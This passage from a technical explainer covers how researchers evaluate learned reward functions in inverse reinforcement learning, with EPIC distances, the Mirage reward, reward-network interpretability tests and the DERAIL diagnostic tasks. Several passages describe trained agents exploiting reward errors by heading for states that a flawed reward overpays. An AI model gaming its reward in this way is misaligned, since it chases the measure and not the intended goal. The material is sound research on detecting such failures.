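An RL-trained expert usually takes a narrow path through its environment, so a learned reward can be right everywhere the expert goes and wrong elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues built such a reward for the maze and called it Mirage. It is identical to the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it pays more than the goal does. The EPIC distance between the two depends on where the sampled transitions come from:

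| Source of transitions | EPIC distance of Mirage |
|---|---|
| Expert | 0.00005 |
| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Mirage appears to match the true reward almost perfectly on the expert's transitions, but an agent trained on it had a true return of −30.4, about as bad as that of an agent trained on state-action AIRL's reward.

A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose a learned reward is correct in 999 states out of 1,000 but gives 10 instead of 0 in the last one, while the true reward is never more than 1. The average error is only 0.01, but an agent trained on the learned reward will go to that last state and stay there if it can, and it will receive almost no true reward. Training steers the agent toward the states with the highest learned reward, including those where it is high by mistake.

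The theory allows for this, because the regret bound contains K, which becomes enormous if the new agent spends its time in states that hardly appear in the sample. *STARC* similarly points out that a reward's accuracy on a test set applies to one distribution of data, and optimising the reward changes that distribution. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average rewards misses errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training more, so it compares the whole distribution of rewards.

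McKinney and colleagues found a natural counterpart to Mirage, which was an artificial case. In a small environment with two rooms, the true reward was given for staying in the inner room. The policies that supplied the training data rarely left that room, and a single reward network sometimes gave falsely high values to states in the other one. Some of the new agents trained on these learned rewards earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks prevented these failures, since the average is less likely to contain an extreme error.

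Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling a broad range of plausible transitions. Their mixture has a 5% chance at each step of switching between the expert and a random policy, so it gets past the wall but also leaves the expert's route. The choice of sample mattered much less for the rewards that an algorithm had learned than for Mirage. The distances varied by less than a factor of two across the three samples, and the ranking stayed the same.

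The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers such distances particularly suitable when a dataset includes the true rewards, as D4RL's files do. Using a file of expert behaviour alone would repeat the Mirage problem, so it would be better to add data from random or partly trained agents. EPIC also needs rewards for transitions that are not in any file. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons where the sample covers few of the possible transitions.

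Comparing whole trajectories is simpler. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories, because training policies in its environments would take too many resources. The paper describes this as a strong measure if the set is large and diverse. But shaping can change the ranking if the trajectories begin in different states. Gleave and colleagues tried a related method that correlates the returns of whole episodes, and for this reason it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

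### Looking inside the learned reward

A distance measures how wrong a learned reward is but doesn't identify its specific flaws. To find them, Michaud and colleagues looked at which parts of an image a reward network responds to, then altered the image to test their interpretation.

In one of Michaud and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block that appeared in either of two corners. They trained a network on an expert's transitions to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. The network should have used the first image to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent had covered it, but its output depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that it was only detecting whether a goal block was visible, since the block disappears when the agent covers it.

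Tests on altered images confirmed the guess. When the researchers deleted the goal, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0. With many goals, it was negative.

Surprisingly, this reward still worked in a version of the grid with two goals, where agents trained on it had almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

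Their Atari results show the same gap between what a reward network responds to and how well an agent trained on it performs. The Seaquest network relied on the score display, but the Breakout network did not. They trained new PPO agents on the rewards from each network, with and without the score on the screen.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
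|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the score made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, but agents trained on that output did no worse relative to agents trained on the true reward. In Breakout, agents trained on the network's output earned less than 40% of the true-reward agents' return, even though the network attended to the ball and seemed sound. The table gives one average per condition and no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

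In a task with very few variables, researchers can plot the whole reward. Silue and colleagues mapped the action with the highest learned reward at each position and velocity in MountainCar, and so discovered AIRL's bias towards pushing right. "No thrust" was not the best choice anywhere on AIRL's map. Such a map shows whether a reward steers an agent towards the expert's strategy, but not whether it matches the true reward. MountainCar's true reward is −1 for every step, whatever the action, so a map of it would show no preference.

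### DERAIL: one failure at a time

When a method fails on a simulated robot, the cause could be the reward, the exploration, the network or a bug. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, designed small tasks that each test for one problem. They ran common methods on them with 15 random seeds and mostly default settings. These are some of the results:

| Task | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
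| RiskyPath | Actions with uncertain outcomes | Original maximum-entropy IRL did badly; the causal version did well |
| EarlyTerm | Bias from how episodes end | Two implementations of GAIL favoured long episodes and a third favoured short ones |
| Parabola | Continuous actions | One implementation of AIRL came close to the expert; another did worse than random |
| LargestSum | Many inputs | Behavioural cloning matched the expert; most other methods did not |
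| InitShift | A starting point the expert never used | Every method that learned from demonstrations failed |

The results for EarlyTerm and Parabola show that two programs with the same name can behave in opposite ways, so comparisons between published scores can be misleading.

InitShift isolates the coverage problem. An agent turns left or right twice and arrives at one of four endings, which pay 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The expert always turns right twice and earns 2. The learner starts after a left turn, so it can earn 1 by turning left again or −1 by turning right. The demonstrations contain no information about this choice. Methods that learned a reward for states and actions did worse than random because they rewarded turning right, as the expert always had. Methods with state-only rewards did about as well as random. A method that learned from comparisons between the learner's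 own attempts solved the task easily.

In DERAIL, Freire and colleagues computed the optimal policy by value iteration where they could and wrote the expert by hand elsewhere, instead of training experts with RL. A trained agent's mistakes would have added another possible cause of failure. DERAIL scores the final policy, not the learned reward, but the tasks are so small that a researcher can usually work out what went wrong.

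### When the demonstrator is a person

EPIC, DARD and STARC can measure a learned reward's error only if the true reward is available, and nobody has a human demonstrator's true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that reward learning is useful precisely when the true reward is unavailable, so researchers can learn little from EPIC alone about the accuracy of rewards learned for real tasks.

Gleave and colleagues suggest partial substitutes. Researchers could train a stand-in reward on a large set of human data, then compare other learned rewards with it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality:

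distance(learned, true) ≤ distance(learned, stand-in) + distance(stand-in, true)

If a learned reward is 0.1 from the stand-in and the stand-in is 0.15 from the true reward, the learned reward is at most 0.25 from the true one. With a human demonstrator, however, the distance between the stand-in and the true reward is unknown.

Researchers could also compare rewards learned by different methods or from different data. Gleave and colleagues argue that a reward is more likely to be correct if many methods learn a similar one. Such similarity is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption about how people choose. If they all assume that the demonstrator plans ahead, they may all learn the same wrong reward from someone short-sighted.

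Without the true reward, researchers can still use retraining and altered inputs, but a person must judge the results instead of a formula. Michaud and colleagues could have found the fault in their grid-world network this way, because a person can see that an agent has not reached a goal when the grid contains none.
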